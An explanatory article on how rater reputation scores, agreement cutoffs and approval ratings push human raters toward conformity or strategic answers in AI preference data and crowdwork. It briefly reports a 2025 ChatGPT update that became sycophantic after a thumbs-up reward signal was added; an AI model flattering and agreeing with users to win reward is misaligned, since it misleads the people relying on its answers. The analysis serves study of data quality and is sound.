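# Rater reputation and strategic rating in human feedback for AI

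## What is a rater's reputation, and where does it enter AI training?

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments. They hire people to mark which of a model's answers are better, and they use those marks to adjust the model. A rater is a person who judges AI outputs or other people's contributions on a website. To tell good raters from bad ones, many companies keep a running score of each rater's past work, called the rater's reputation, and let it affect what the rater may do next, what the rater earns, or how much the rater's opinion counts.

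A reputation gives raters a reason to be careful, but also a reason to rate strategically. Strategic raters choose a rating, or what to rate, for its effect on their own score, pay or influence instead of giving their honest judgment. One common form is conformity, in which raters report what they expect others to say instead of their own view.

It is hard to know how often this happens in AI training. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert calls collecting preference data the most opaque part of the process and adds that outsiders almost never see the instructions raters follow. Most of what researchers know about scored raters therefore comes from other paid online work, volunteer communities and mathematical models.

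### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to break bad news to a friend, and a rater sees that prompt with two candidate answers and picks the first. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the record of this choice as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and Z is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if the second did. Raters may also indicate how strongly they prefer an answer. Those for early versions of Anthropic's Claude placed each pair on an eight-point scale with no neutral middle. But Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces such scales to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a confident choice and a guess are recorded the same way.

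The entry joins a large dataset, and from the dataset the company trains a reward model. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, that is higher the more people are likely to prefer the answer. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

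The chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on how far A's number exceeds B's. It is 50% when the numbers are equal and about 73% when A's is one point higher. Training adjusts the numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe training the reward model and then the chatbot as the second and third stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the first stage, the company fine-tunes the model on selected example answers. A shorter method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs.

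On either route, the label stands in for what people prefer. Liu and colleagues think most developers assume, without noticing, that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If 70% of people would prefer A, a label would favour A with probability 0.7. This assumption doesn't account for raters who prefer B but click A.

Some feedback comes from people with no reputation to protect, such as ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They aren't paid for their clicks and don't get further work from them. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on these clicks, and it said, in a passage quoted on the developer Simon Willison's weblog, that this and other changes had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI believed that the clicks still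 favoured agreeable answers, so removing reputation would not by itself give a company unbiased data.

### What raters do today

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and an interview with a person who works on the project, in which OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations with the usernames removed. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several generated responses. According to the instruction guide, answers should reflect the user's intent, help accurately, and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The project's aims include making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as human. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

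The pay is more than $50 an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarised Cox's reporting. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and said the rules keep shifting and often clash. Other raters earn much less for similar work. Nieman Lab interviewed a freelancer on the platform Outlier who scores anonymised chats against a rubric in half-hour blocks, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour.

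Project Lily's contractors choose their tasks, so a contractor worried about a score could avoid the hard ones without giving a dishonest rating. They also judge by a guide, which changes what honesty means. The Lily rules forbid ChatGPT from saying things like "as a chef, I like to...". A rater who finds that line charming but marks it down because the guide forbids it is rating honestly, because the job is to give a sincere reading of how the guide applies. The same rater would be rating strategically if they thought the guide allowed the line but marked it down for fear of a reviewer. An observer would see the same rating in both cases. Lambert lists it as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

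### Where the score comes from

The crudest score is an approval rate, the share of a person's past work that buyers accepted. It was the main measure of reputation on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that stopped taking work on September 30, 2026. Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig, writing for the research firm CloudResearch, explain that workers are paid and their rate rises when a buyer accepts their work, and that they lose the pay and their rate falls when the buyer rejects it. The rate is less informative when buyers are lenient. Edelman and colleagues say that academic researchers often hesitate to reject any work, and that fraudulent workers exploit this.

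A gold question is a task with a known answer that the buyer mixes in with ordinary tasks to test the rater. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the buyer supplied an answer key when creating the job, and the software marked the work as soon as it came in, according to the company's *Assignment Review Policies*. In an example from its *Review Policy Use Cases*, a worker screens 20 photos for inappropriate content. The buyer already knows the answers for five of them and uses the other 15 answers only if the worker gets at least four of those five right.

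That test works better for photo labels than for preferences. On yes-or-no questions, a worker who flips a coin passes about 19% of the time, and one who is right nine times in ten passes about 92% of the time. But if the five gold questions compare chatbot answers, and 70% of honest people agree with the key on each one, then honest raters drawn at random for each question would pass only about 53% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that preference data usually have no true label, because raters may legitimately prefer different things.

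A company can score raters without an answer key by comparing their answers with one another. An agreement score is a reputation computed from how often a rater's answers match those of other raters or the final decision. Mechanical Turk automated this kind of comparison. Under its *HIT Review Policies*, the software looked for a majority answer among several workers and could approve the work that matched it. Approval brought pay and a higher approval rate, so a buyer who turned this on rewarded workers for agreeing with the majority.

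Lastly, a more senior person can read the work and grade it. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some OpenAI contractors review other contractors' work, on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. Part of their job is to catch raters who hand their work to a chatbot, and the firms that supply the raters have fired several for doing so. Liu and colleagues describe expert checking as the industry's usual method and argue that it performs poorly on preferences. An expert who disagrees with a rater may have found a careless answer or only a difference in taste, and the finished model's performance is too delayed and too mixed a signal to show which.

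### What the score decides

Companies use reputation first to control access. A buyer on Mechanical Turk could close a task to everyone below a chosen approval rate. A privilege threshold is a fixed score or number of contributions at which a rater gains a new power, such as voting, reviewing or taking better-paid tasks. A rater just below a threshold has a much stronger incentive to earn one more point than a rater far above it.

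Reputation can also set pay or rank. Liu and colleagues analyse two simple contracts of this kind. The first uses a threshold, paying one amount if the rater passes a check and another if not. In the second, pay rises linearly with the measured quality of the work, without a threshold.

The third use is rater weighting, which means counting some raters' judgments more than others', or dropping some, when combining ratings. In a second example in the *Review Policy Use Cases*, three workers judge every photo. The buyer compares their answers on the 15 photos that have no answer key, and disregards any worker who missed more than one of the five gold questions. Weighting affects the trained model more directly than access and pay do. Those change how raters behave, but weighting also changes whose preferences the reward model learns, even if every rater is honest. When a company drops raters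 for disagreeing with the majority, the dataset will show more consensus than the population has.

### Telling strategy from error, fatigue and sabotage

Raters can give misleading labels even when they aren't protecting a score. Some of these labels are honest mistakes, which are more likely when rules change or conflict, and others result from haste. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Casilli reposted a Guardian report on the people who rate Google's AI. One rater at first had 30 minutes for each task, but after six months she had 15 minutes to read, check and rate responses of around 500 words. She came to doubt the quality of her own work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long strain could also push judgments in a consistent direction. Raters under the same conditions might then shift together, and collecting more labels would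 not average the shift away. This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it.

Other raters do not try, or try to do harm. One contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst output on purpose. Neither this carelessness nor this sabotage is strategic rating, because the contractor was not after a better score.

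These causes are hard to tell apart in the data. Suppose 60% of the labels for a pair of answers favour A. This could happen if 60% of people prefer A and every rater was honest. It could also happen if 70% prefer A and raters flipped a coin on half of their judgments, which is how Liu and colleagues model carelessness, or if 70% prefer A and a quarter of the raters deliberately reversed their choices. The result would also be the same if only 55% prefer A and one rater in nine always reported the majority view. Liu and colleagues cite studies that put the noise in many preference datasets above 20%, but such a total cannot be divided among the causes after the fact.

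Strategic rating, unlike confusion and the other problems, responds to the scoring rule. If a company changes the rule, or tells raters that a batch will not count, a strategic rater will rate differently. People also work harder when somebody checks, so a change in ratings does not by itself show strategy. The change must move the rater away from the considered view he or she gives when nothing depends on it. To run this test, a researcher must know who gave each rating and what that person stood to gain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets open to outside analysis usually hold the prompt, the responses and the label, and often a timestamp, but do not reliably identify the rater.

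### Why look at community moderation?

Volunteer websites keep much fuller records. On Slashdot, a technology news site, readers rate comments, and other readers have judged those ratings. Members of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, gain privileges as their reputation rises. Wikipedia editors have a public history that others consult before giving them more authority. On X's Community Notes, where users rate notes that add context to posts, a contributor's record of past ratings affects what they may do. People on all these sites gain influence partly through how they contribute or judge, so researchers can look for changes in behaviour as people near a reward or after they get it.

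Votes from such sites have also been used directly in AI training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an early case in which researchers first trained preference models on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with about 70% of the mixture coming from Stack Exchange. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, from 2022, holds 385,000 preferences drawn from 18 Reddit forums. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which still uses the dataset, explains that a comment counts as preferred over another if it was posted later but has a higher score. The timing matters because the older comment has had longer to collect votes. *WorldPM* (2025) uses a simpler rule on posts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. Of two responses to the same question, the one with the higher total of upvotes minus downvotes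 counts as preferred. Under either rule, a vote cast for a selfish reason counts as much as a sincere one, although a single vote seldom decides which response is preferred.

The comparison with paid raters is weak in two ways. Volunteers can leave, and they risk losing standing or a privilege, whereas a contractor may lose the month's income. Higher stakes could make paid raters more strategic or more careful. Stack Exchange members can also see their score and look up the score they need for the next privilege, so they can work toward it, whereas raters in AI pipelines may not know how their graders judge them. One of the documents that Cox obtained, for example, forbids reviewers to tell a rater why they suspect the rater of using AI. Raters who don't know the criteria can't tailor their work to them precisely, but they may be overly cautious on every task.

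## When does protecting a score pay better than rating honestly?

Protecting a score pays better when the rater expects the scorer to reject an honest answer and enough of the rater's income depends on the result. Suppose a rater compares two chatbot answers, A and B, and thinks A is better. The scorer, which may be an answer key, a reviewer or the majority of other raters, will accept one of them. Let p be the rater's estimate of the probability that the scorer accepts A, V the future income from one more accepted answer, and h the amount the rater would pay to avoid giving a false report.

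Reporting A is worth pV + h on average, and reporting B is worth (1 − p)V. Honesty is at least as good when

p ≥ 1/2 − h/(2V)

Suppose an accepted answer is worth 50 cents in later work and the rater would give up 10 cents to avoid a false report. The right-hand side is then 0.4, so a rater who gives A a 45% chance of acceptance reports it honestly. At 30%, the rater switches to B because the switch adds 20 cents of expected income, more than the 10 cents the rater would give up to stay honest. Raters with no scruples (h = 0) report whichever answer is more likely to be accepted. Raters with any scruples report honestly when the score doesn't affect later income.

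The rater's own opinion affects the expected income only through p. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) notes that, as a result, two raters with opposite opinions but the same expectations about everyone else face the same rewards. The same report therefore pays best for both, though only one of them can give it truthfully.

The model also assumes that raters have a settled opinion to report or hide, but some may not. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently raters applied their own judgments of harm and found that excluding the less consistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A rater without a firm view loses little by switching to the answer they expect from the majority, so h is small. That majority may also depend on who else is in the pool.

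### Fifty comparisons and a 66% cutoff

Suppose a company keeps only raters who match the majority on at least 66% of their scored comparisons, and one rater has 50 to do. On 35 ordinary comparisons, this rater's honest answers match the majority 80% of the time. The other 15 are contested, perhaps because they concern how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving, and the rater's honest answers match only 30% of the time. Each comparison has two possible answers, so giving the opposite answer on the contested ones would match 70% of the time.

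| Plan | Expected matches | Expected score | Chance of reaching 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 50 honestly | 28 + 4.5 = 32.5 of 50 | 65% | about 50% |
| Conform on the 15 contested items | 28 + 10.5 = 38.5 of 50 | 77% | about 97% |
| Skip the contested items | 28 of 35 | 80% | about 97% |

The honest rater in this example is no lazier or less able than the others, but with average luck scores 65% and loses the job, while a rater who conforms or skips keeps it comfortably. Because luck varies, an honest rater would keep the job about half the time, if each match is independent of the others. But if the company checks each new batch of 50 separately, only about 7% of honest raters get through four batches, compared with about 90% of those who conform.

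Conforming on only two of the contested items would raise the expected score to 66.6%. But the rater would still fail about four times in ten, so a cautious rater would conform on many more.

Real cutoffs and agreement rates are in this range. When OpenAI chose raters in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it "soft" rejected those who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception among AI agents, used raters with approval rates of at least 99%, hired through Prolific, a marketplace for study participants. Two raters read each of 53 transcripts and agreed on 68% of the questions in one part of the task and 76% in the other, so even people with nearly perfect reputations would not be far above a 66% cutoff.

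On more subjective tasks, many raters could fall below an agreement cutoff. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) reports that 27 of 82 raters judging whether items expressed disgust had very low agreement with the majority, after correcting for chance. Some may have been careless, and others may have sincerely disagreed.

### Skipping, coasting and saving up trust

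In the example, raters who can choose their tasks, as Project Lily's contractors can, get the best expected score by skipping. Skipping distorts the data even when every submitted rating is honest. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A, 30 prefer B, and half of those 30 skip the comparison to protect their scores. A's share of the recorded answers rises from 70% to 82%.

Raters can also save effort where they expect no check. Suppose care raises the chance of an acceptable answer from 50% to 80% but takes an extra 10 cents' worth of time, and an acceptable answer is worth $1 if somebody checks it. Care then pays only if the chance of a check is above one in three. A rater who learns to recognise gold questions can be careful on those and guess on the rest.

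An agreement score can cover every item that several raters answer, but it gives them little reason to think hard about contested ones. If the other raters split evenly, thinking harder can't raise a rater's chance of matching one of them above 50%. A rater can sometimes score well without even reading the items. In the second part of the task in *Inter-Agent Influence*, raters said whether an automated classification was correct, and the published figures imply that about 83% of their answers were yes. Someone who always said yes would have matched another rater about 83% of the time, more often than the real raters matched each other. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone did this, but a company that paid for agreement on such a task would reward raters for always saying yes.

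A longer plan is to earn trust on easy items and use it later. A rater who matches the majority on 190 of 200 easy comparisons has a score of 95%. If the score covers the rater's whole history, the rater can then answer about 160 contested items honestly, at the 30% match rate, before falling below 66%. Here the earned trust protects honesty, but the rater could equally use it to put in less effort or to push the AI toward a personal cause. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport to sway the trained model. Those raters have no score to protect, but in a system that filters by reputation they would have good reason to conform until they had earned some influence. A company could limit this by counting only the latest 50 answers, but that would also stop honest dissenters from building up trust to use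 later.

### Why a cutoff presses hardest on raters near it

Under a cutoff, V differs between raters, because an extra match matters only if it moves the rater across it. The next table keeps the 15 contested items as before and varies how well the rater does on the 35 ordinary ones.

| Match rate on ordinary items | Expected honest score | Chance of passing if honest | Chance of passing if conforming |
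|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75.5% | 99% | over 99% |
| 85% | 68.5% | 74% | over 99% |
| 80% | 65% | 50% | 97% |
| 60% | 51% | 2% | 39% |
| 45% | 40.5% | under 1% | 3% |

The strongest rater gains almost nothing by conforming and the weakest gains little, but the rater just below the cutoff nearly doubles the chance of keeping the job. A rater just above the cutoff also has a lot to gain, because one unlucky batch could lose them the job. If losing the job costs $1,000, the first conforming answer is worth about $50 to the rater at 80%. The fifteenth is worth less than $10, because by then the rater is fairly safe.

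If pay instead rises steadily with the score, each extra match is worth the same to every rater. That spreads out the pressure to match but doesn't remove it, because the popular answer still earns more than the honest one on contested items. Liu and colleagues compare how well the two kinds of contract motivate effort, measuring how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it saw each rater's quality directly. With n checked answers, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a threshold. To cut the shortfall to a tenth, a company needs ten times as many checks with steadily rising pay, and several times more than that with a threshold. This result assumes that raters can adjust their effort smoothly. Earlier work found thresholds better when people choose among a few fixed levels of effort.

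Finance research gives some support to the idea that a good reputation frees people to disagree. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) identifies conditions under which fund managers with good reputations invest in their own information while those with poor reputations copy others. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* implies that a high reputation softens the penalty for a bad outcome and makes people less likely to follow the crowd, although earlier research pointed to a different effect. Neither model has a fixed cutoff, so neither has an equivalent of the rater at 45%, who has almost nothing left to protect.

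### Guessing what other people will guess

Raters who depend on an agreement score have to guess what the others will say, and the others may be guessing too. Keynes described this problem in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), using the example of a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preference of all the competitors. A sensible competitor ignores personal taste and picks the faces that the others are likely to pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Keynes thought that professional investors put their effort into anticipating "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

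Raters who are scored on agreement can all submit ratings that none of them believes. Suppose every rater prefers short answers but believes that the others prefer long ones. They all choose the long answers, and their perfect scores seem to confirm the belief. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that raters paid for matching can each collect the maximum by agreeing to submit the same report every time. They may not need to talk to each other to do this. *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) imagines teaching assistants who grade exams, expect a reward for agreeing with their colleagues, and believe that those colleagues may be grading by some prejudice. An assistant who wants the reward should then grade by the same prejudice.

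Economists call it reputational herding when people copy others to look competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers may ignore what they know and copy other managers, and that this can be rational if they worry about their standing in the job market. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sets out a simple version of their model. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and each has a private signal about whether the investment is good. Smart managers all get the same informative signal, while dumb managers get noise. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is smart.

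Suppose half of all managers are smart, their signals are right 60% of the time, and the investment is as likely to be good as bad. The first manager gets a bad signal and declines. The second gets a good signal. If observers take both decisions at face value, the chance they will give that the second manager is smart depends on what he or she does and how the investment turns out:

| The second manager | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
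|---|---|---|
| Invests, against the first | 40% | 27% |
| Declines, like the first | 62% | 57% |

A manager who is wrong along with others keeps a better reputation than one who is right alone. Two smart managers would never disagree, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them is dumb. Keynes had made the same point about investors: "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". A company that assumes good raters agree gives its raters the same reason to copy each other.

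Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required smart people to make some of the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen's reply, *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (2000), showed that this is generally unnecessary. If an investment already looks somewhat more likely to succeed than fail, the first manager's decision to invest makes success look even more likely. A second manager with a bad signal may then follow, even when the two signals are independent.

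A rater can face a similar temptation with nobody to copy. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who reports a private signal and an observer who later compares the report with the truth to judge the expert's ability. Suppose 80% of chatbot answers are harmless and a rater's impressions are right 75% of the time. If an answer strikes the rater as harmful, the chance that it is harmful is only 43%, because harmful answers are rare. The rater therefore looks more competent by saying "harmless". When there are only two possible ratings, honest reporting can last only if the prior probability of the likelier one is no higher than the expert's average accuracy, which is 75% in this example.

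"Harmless" is the rater's honest best guess here. But the company wanted to know how this particular answer looked, and if every rater reasons this way, every answer will be rated "harmless". When signals come in fine gradations instead of two values, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that fully honest reporting is almost never stable. In their main examples, experts shade their reports toward what people already expect, because an extreme report looks as if it came from a bad signal. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), an earlier version of the theory, concluded that such experts can credibly convey the direction of their information but not its intensity. If that holds for people who rate AI answers, the strength of preference they mark on an eight-point scale may be less trustworthy than their choice of answer.

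People in a laboratory behave partly as this theory implies. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, showed each reporter the outer colour of a ball with a hidden core. For half the balls, on average, the outer colour always matched the core, and for the rest it gave no information about the core. An evaluator then saw the report and the core and estimated the probability that the reporter had been well informed. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher. They could lie only by calling an orange ball blue when blue cores were more common.

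When 60% of the cores were blue, honesty could be stable in theory, and reporters chose to be truthful 49% of the time. This fell to 37% when 80% were blue and lying paid clearly better. About 30% of reporters were mostly truthful in both conditions and 41% mostly lied in both, while only 15% switched in line with the theory. Replacing the evaluators with software that took every report at face value raised truthfulness by 17 percentage points in the 60% condition but made no clear difference in the 80% condition. Because the researchers knew what each reporter had seen, this is much cleaner evidence of misreporting than a set of AI ratings could provide. But people seldom have strong opinions about the colour of a ball, and raters might hold to a real opinion more stubbornly.

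### When honesty is still the best policy

Under an agreement score, honest raters do well if they expect most others to share their judgment. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* states the condition for a choice between high and low. Whichever one a rater privately thinks is right, they must believe that another rater is more likely to agree than disagree. In an example from *Peer Truth Serum*, a rater expects a score of 0.7 from the honest report and 0.3 from the other one. The rater with 50 comparisons is in this position on the 35 ordinary ones. Holding a view usually makes people think it is somewhat more common, but that may not be enough. A rater whose estimate of the support for A rises from 20% to 30% after choosing A still expects to be in the minority.

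Gold questions can remove the need to guess what other raters think, as long as someone established the answers independently. Raters who can't tell the gold questions from the others, and who believe their best judgment is most likely to match the answer key, have no reason to report anything else. But if the key only records its writer's taste, raters will try to learn that taste.

A company can also ask raters outright for the judgment it scores them against. OpenAI researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" when they trained InstructGPT, and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Predicting the researchers' verdict is then an honest answer, as with Project Lily's guide, but it distorts the data if the company believes it is collecting the raters' own preferences. Payments can also help. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a suitable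 schedule of rewards would restore honesty in their model, and peer prediction schemes are designed to do the same where no true answer exists.

Finally, raters can conform only if they have some idea how the others will answer. A rater who has no idea puts p at one half on every contested item and loses nothing by answering honestly. Telling raters which of their answers differed from the majority's would help them learn the guide, but it would also help them predict the majority.

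## How do paid crowdworkers respond to approval ratings?

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers responded to the risk of rejection by taking more care and avoiding tasks where rejection seemed likely. It is much less clear whether they also changed honest answers to please buyers, because most of the experiments used tasks with right answers. The ratings became less useful over time because buyers dislike giving bad ones.

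### What a rejection cost

By default, a task on Mechanical Turk required workers to have an approval rate of at least 95%, although buyers couldn't see any individual worker's rate. Buyers could reject work without giving a reason and still keep it. Workers had no comparable protection. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues point out in *Taking a HIT* (2016) that the site didn't show workers how often a buyer rejected work, and that a buyer with a bad reputation could open a new account.

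A worker needs 19 acceptances to make up for each rejection at a 95% cutoff, and 99 at a 99% cutoff. Suppose a newcomer has done 200 tasks, of which buyers accepted 198, and another buyer then rejects a batch of 20. The newcomer's rate drops from 99% to 90%, and getting back to 95% takes 220 acceptances in a row, all from buyers who admit people below the usual cutoff. A veteran with 10,000 tasks and the same 99% rate would lose the same pay but would still have a rate of 98.8%. Newcomers therefore risk more than veterans when they work for an unfamiliar buyer.

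### Did a high rate pick out careful workers?

In an experiment published in 2014, researchers gave a personality survey to 458 American workers with approval rates above 95% and 236 with lower rates. About 70% of each group also got three attention checks, one of which asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. Of the high-rated workers, 2.6% failed at least one check, compared with 33.9% of the low-rated workers.

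The high-rated workers also answered related questions more consistently. On a scale measuring how much people enjoy thinking, their consistency was 0.950 out of a possible 1, against 0.865 for the low-rated group. They did not describe themselves in more flattering terms than the low-rated workers did, so there was no sign that they had earned their ratings by learning to say what sounds good. But no buyer would have rejected them for an unflattering answer, so this is weak evidence about how they would respond when an answer could lose them money.

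High-rated workers did less well on unfamiliar checks. For a second experiment, the researchers wrote three new ones. About 20% of high-rated workers with more than 500 completed tasks failed at least one, as did 29% of those with fewer than 100. The new checks may have been harder, since one required simple arithmetic. But experienced workers may also have recognised the old checks, which researchers had used for years. McInnis and colleagues note that workers sometimes told each other how to get past such checks.

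The 2014 experiments compared workers who already had different approval ratings. They are good evidence that workers with higher ratings paid more attention, but they can't show that having a rating made anyone more attentive.

In the second experiment, the researchers also tried to recruit workers with approval ratings below 90%. They collected 537 responses from high-rated workers in less than two days, but only 30 from low-rated workers in ten days, even after raising the pay from 70 cents to $1. They thought it more likely that the rating system had driven careless workers off the site than that buyers were accepting work they should have rejected.

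### Why scores bunch at the top

*Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina et al., 2019) reports that approval rates on Mechanical Turk were often above 97% whatever the quality of the work, and that many buyers never rejected anything because they didn't want to deal with the complaints. A buyer who accepts bad work loses a few cents, but most of the harm falls on the next buyer who relies on the worker's rating.

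The best evidence on how this develops comes from a different marketplace, where employers hire people for jobs such as programming and data entry and rate them from one to five stars. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found that the average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of perfect ratings grew from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces they had data on.

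Better work could explain some of the rise in stars, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with employers' written comments. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Using a model that predicted stars from the comments, the researchers estimated that more than half of the rise over six years came from falling standards, which they call reputation inflation. The true share could be higher, because the comments may also have become kinder.

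The marketplace also asked employers for private feedback, which at first neither the worker nor future employers could see. Private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker four stars or more. Workers couldn't retaliate with a bad rating because the site revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, but they could still complain.

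After ten months, the marketplace began to show future employers an average of each worker's private scores. Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of written comments changed little. Fear of angry workers alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because the marketplace grouped the scores so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers didn't want to harm the worker's prospects.

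An employer who inflates a score out of kindness gains nothing from it, so the rating isn't strategic, but it is still false and encourages other employers to inflate theirs. When most workers have five stars, a four-star rating hurts a worker more, so employers become more reluctant to give one. Four-star ratings then become rarer and even more damaging.

### What can a buyer still learn from a cutoff?

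A buyer can still use a cutoff to exclude very bad workers. Suppose buyers never reject good work and reject only one bad piece in ten. Over a long career, workers' approval rates would then compare as follows with the rates that strict buyers would give them:

| Share of the worker's output that is bad | Rate if buyers reject all of it | Rate if buyers reject a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99.5% |
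| 30% | 70% | 97% |
| 60% | 40% | 94% |

When buyers are this lenient, a worker's approval rate falls below 95% only if more than half of their work is bad. This would explain how a rate below 95% could be strong evidence of bad work in the 2014 experiment, even though a rate above 95% was weak evidence of good work.

The buyer could raise the cutoff to 99%, which in this example excludes anyone whose work is bad more than a tenth of the time. But if buyers mistakenly reject 1% of good work, the best worker in the table drops to about 98.5% and loses access too. A stricter cutoff also gives other workers more reason to avoid a buyer who might make such mistakes.

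### Two ways to get more honest scores

Boomerang, the system that Gaikwad and colleagues built, makes raters bear the consequences of their ratings. A buyer who gives a worker a top rating also gives that worker early access to the buyer's future tasks, so a buyer who overrates a poor worker gets more poor work. Similarly, workers who rate a buyer highly see that buyer's tasks at the top of their list.

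The researchers tested this on 35 buyers, who rated workers who had done three difficult tasks, such as summarising a video. For some buyers, the ratings had no consequences. For the others, a top rating doubled a worker's chance of reappearing in the buyer's next task and a low one halved it. Each buyer then looked at ten sets of three workers and privately picked the best in each set. Honest, detailed ratings should predict these picks.

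Ordinary ratings predicted 3.9 of the ten picks, hardly better than the 3.3 expected from guessing, while Boomerang ratings predicted 4.6. Buyers using Boomerang also gave far fewer top ratings, averaging 8.7 out of 21 instead of 15.2. In a similar test, 42 workers rated buyers, and Boomerang increased the number of correctly predicted picks from 4.5 to 5.6.

These were small experiments with simulated consequences, and most of the picks remained hard to predict. The method also works only when people will meet again. A rater who compares two chatbot answers usually has no further dealings with either chatbot, so a false rating harms the company and later users rather than the rater.

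A marketplace can also change the words on the rating form. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, Garg and Johari (2018) ran a randomised trial on the marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied. They added a question to the form that buyers fill in after a job. Some buyers answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Others chose among descriptions of, for example, how the freelancer compared with the average or with the buyer's expectations. The researchers scored these descriptions from 0 to 5 as well.

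The average rating was 4.59 on the numerical scale and between 3.34 and 3.78 on the verbal scales. About 80% of the numerical ratings were fives. The verbal ratings showed no clear inflation in the 90 days after the launch, whereas the marketplace's average rating had risen from about 3.8 to 4.1 in the three months after it introduced a numerical scale in 2007. By one of Garg and Johari's estimates, the marketplace would need more than twice as many numerical ratings as ratings on the better verbal scales to rank freelancers equally well. But a single verbal rating was hardly better than a single numerical one at predicting whether the buyer would rehire the freelancer.

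One group of buyers saw a verbal scale with a note that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score. The note made almost no difference. The average rating was 3.78 with it and 3.76 without it. This fits poorly with the idea that people inflate ratings mainly because of the consequences. Buyers may have ignored the note, or by 2018 they may have been giving fives out of habit and needed new wording to make them think about the rating.

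### Working harder when rejection is possible

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested whether workers take more care when they might not get paid. They offered 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. The researchers told half of the workers that finding one mistake would guarantee payment, and didn't tell the other half what work would be accepted.

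Among workers with no chance of a bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average. The difference was 1.3 when everyone got an extra dollar. Workers without the guarantee apparently tried harder because they thought poor work might be rejected. They would have lost the payment and lowered their approval rate if that happened, so it's unclear from the experiment how much of the effort came from protecting the rate. Some workers may also have taken the guarantee as a hint that the buyer didn't expect much.

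Ho and colleagues describe the workers' choice with a formula. A worker picks the quality of work, q, that gives the largest value of

B × P(accepted | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

B is the basic payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the worker's cost of producing quality q. The two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs. A buyer can therefore get more effort without paying more by leaving workers unsure how much effort is enough.

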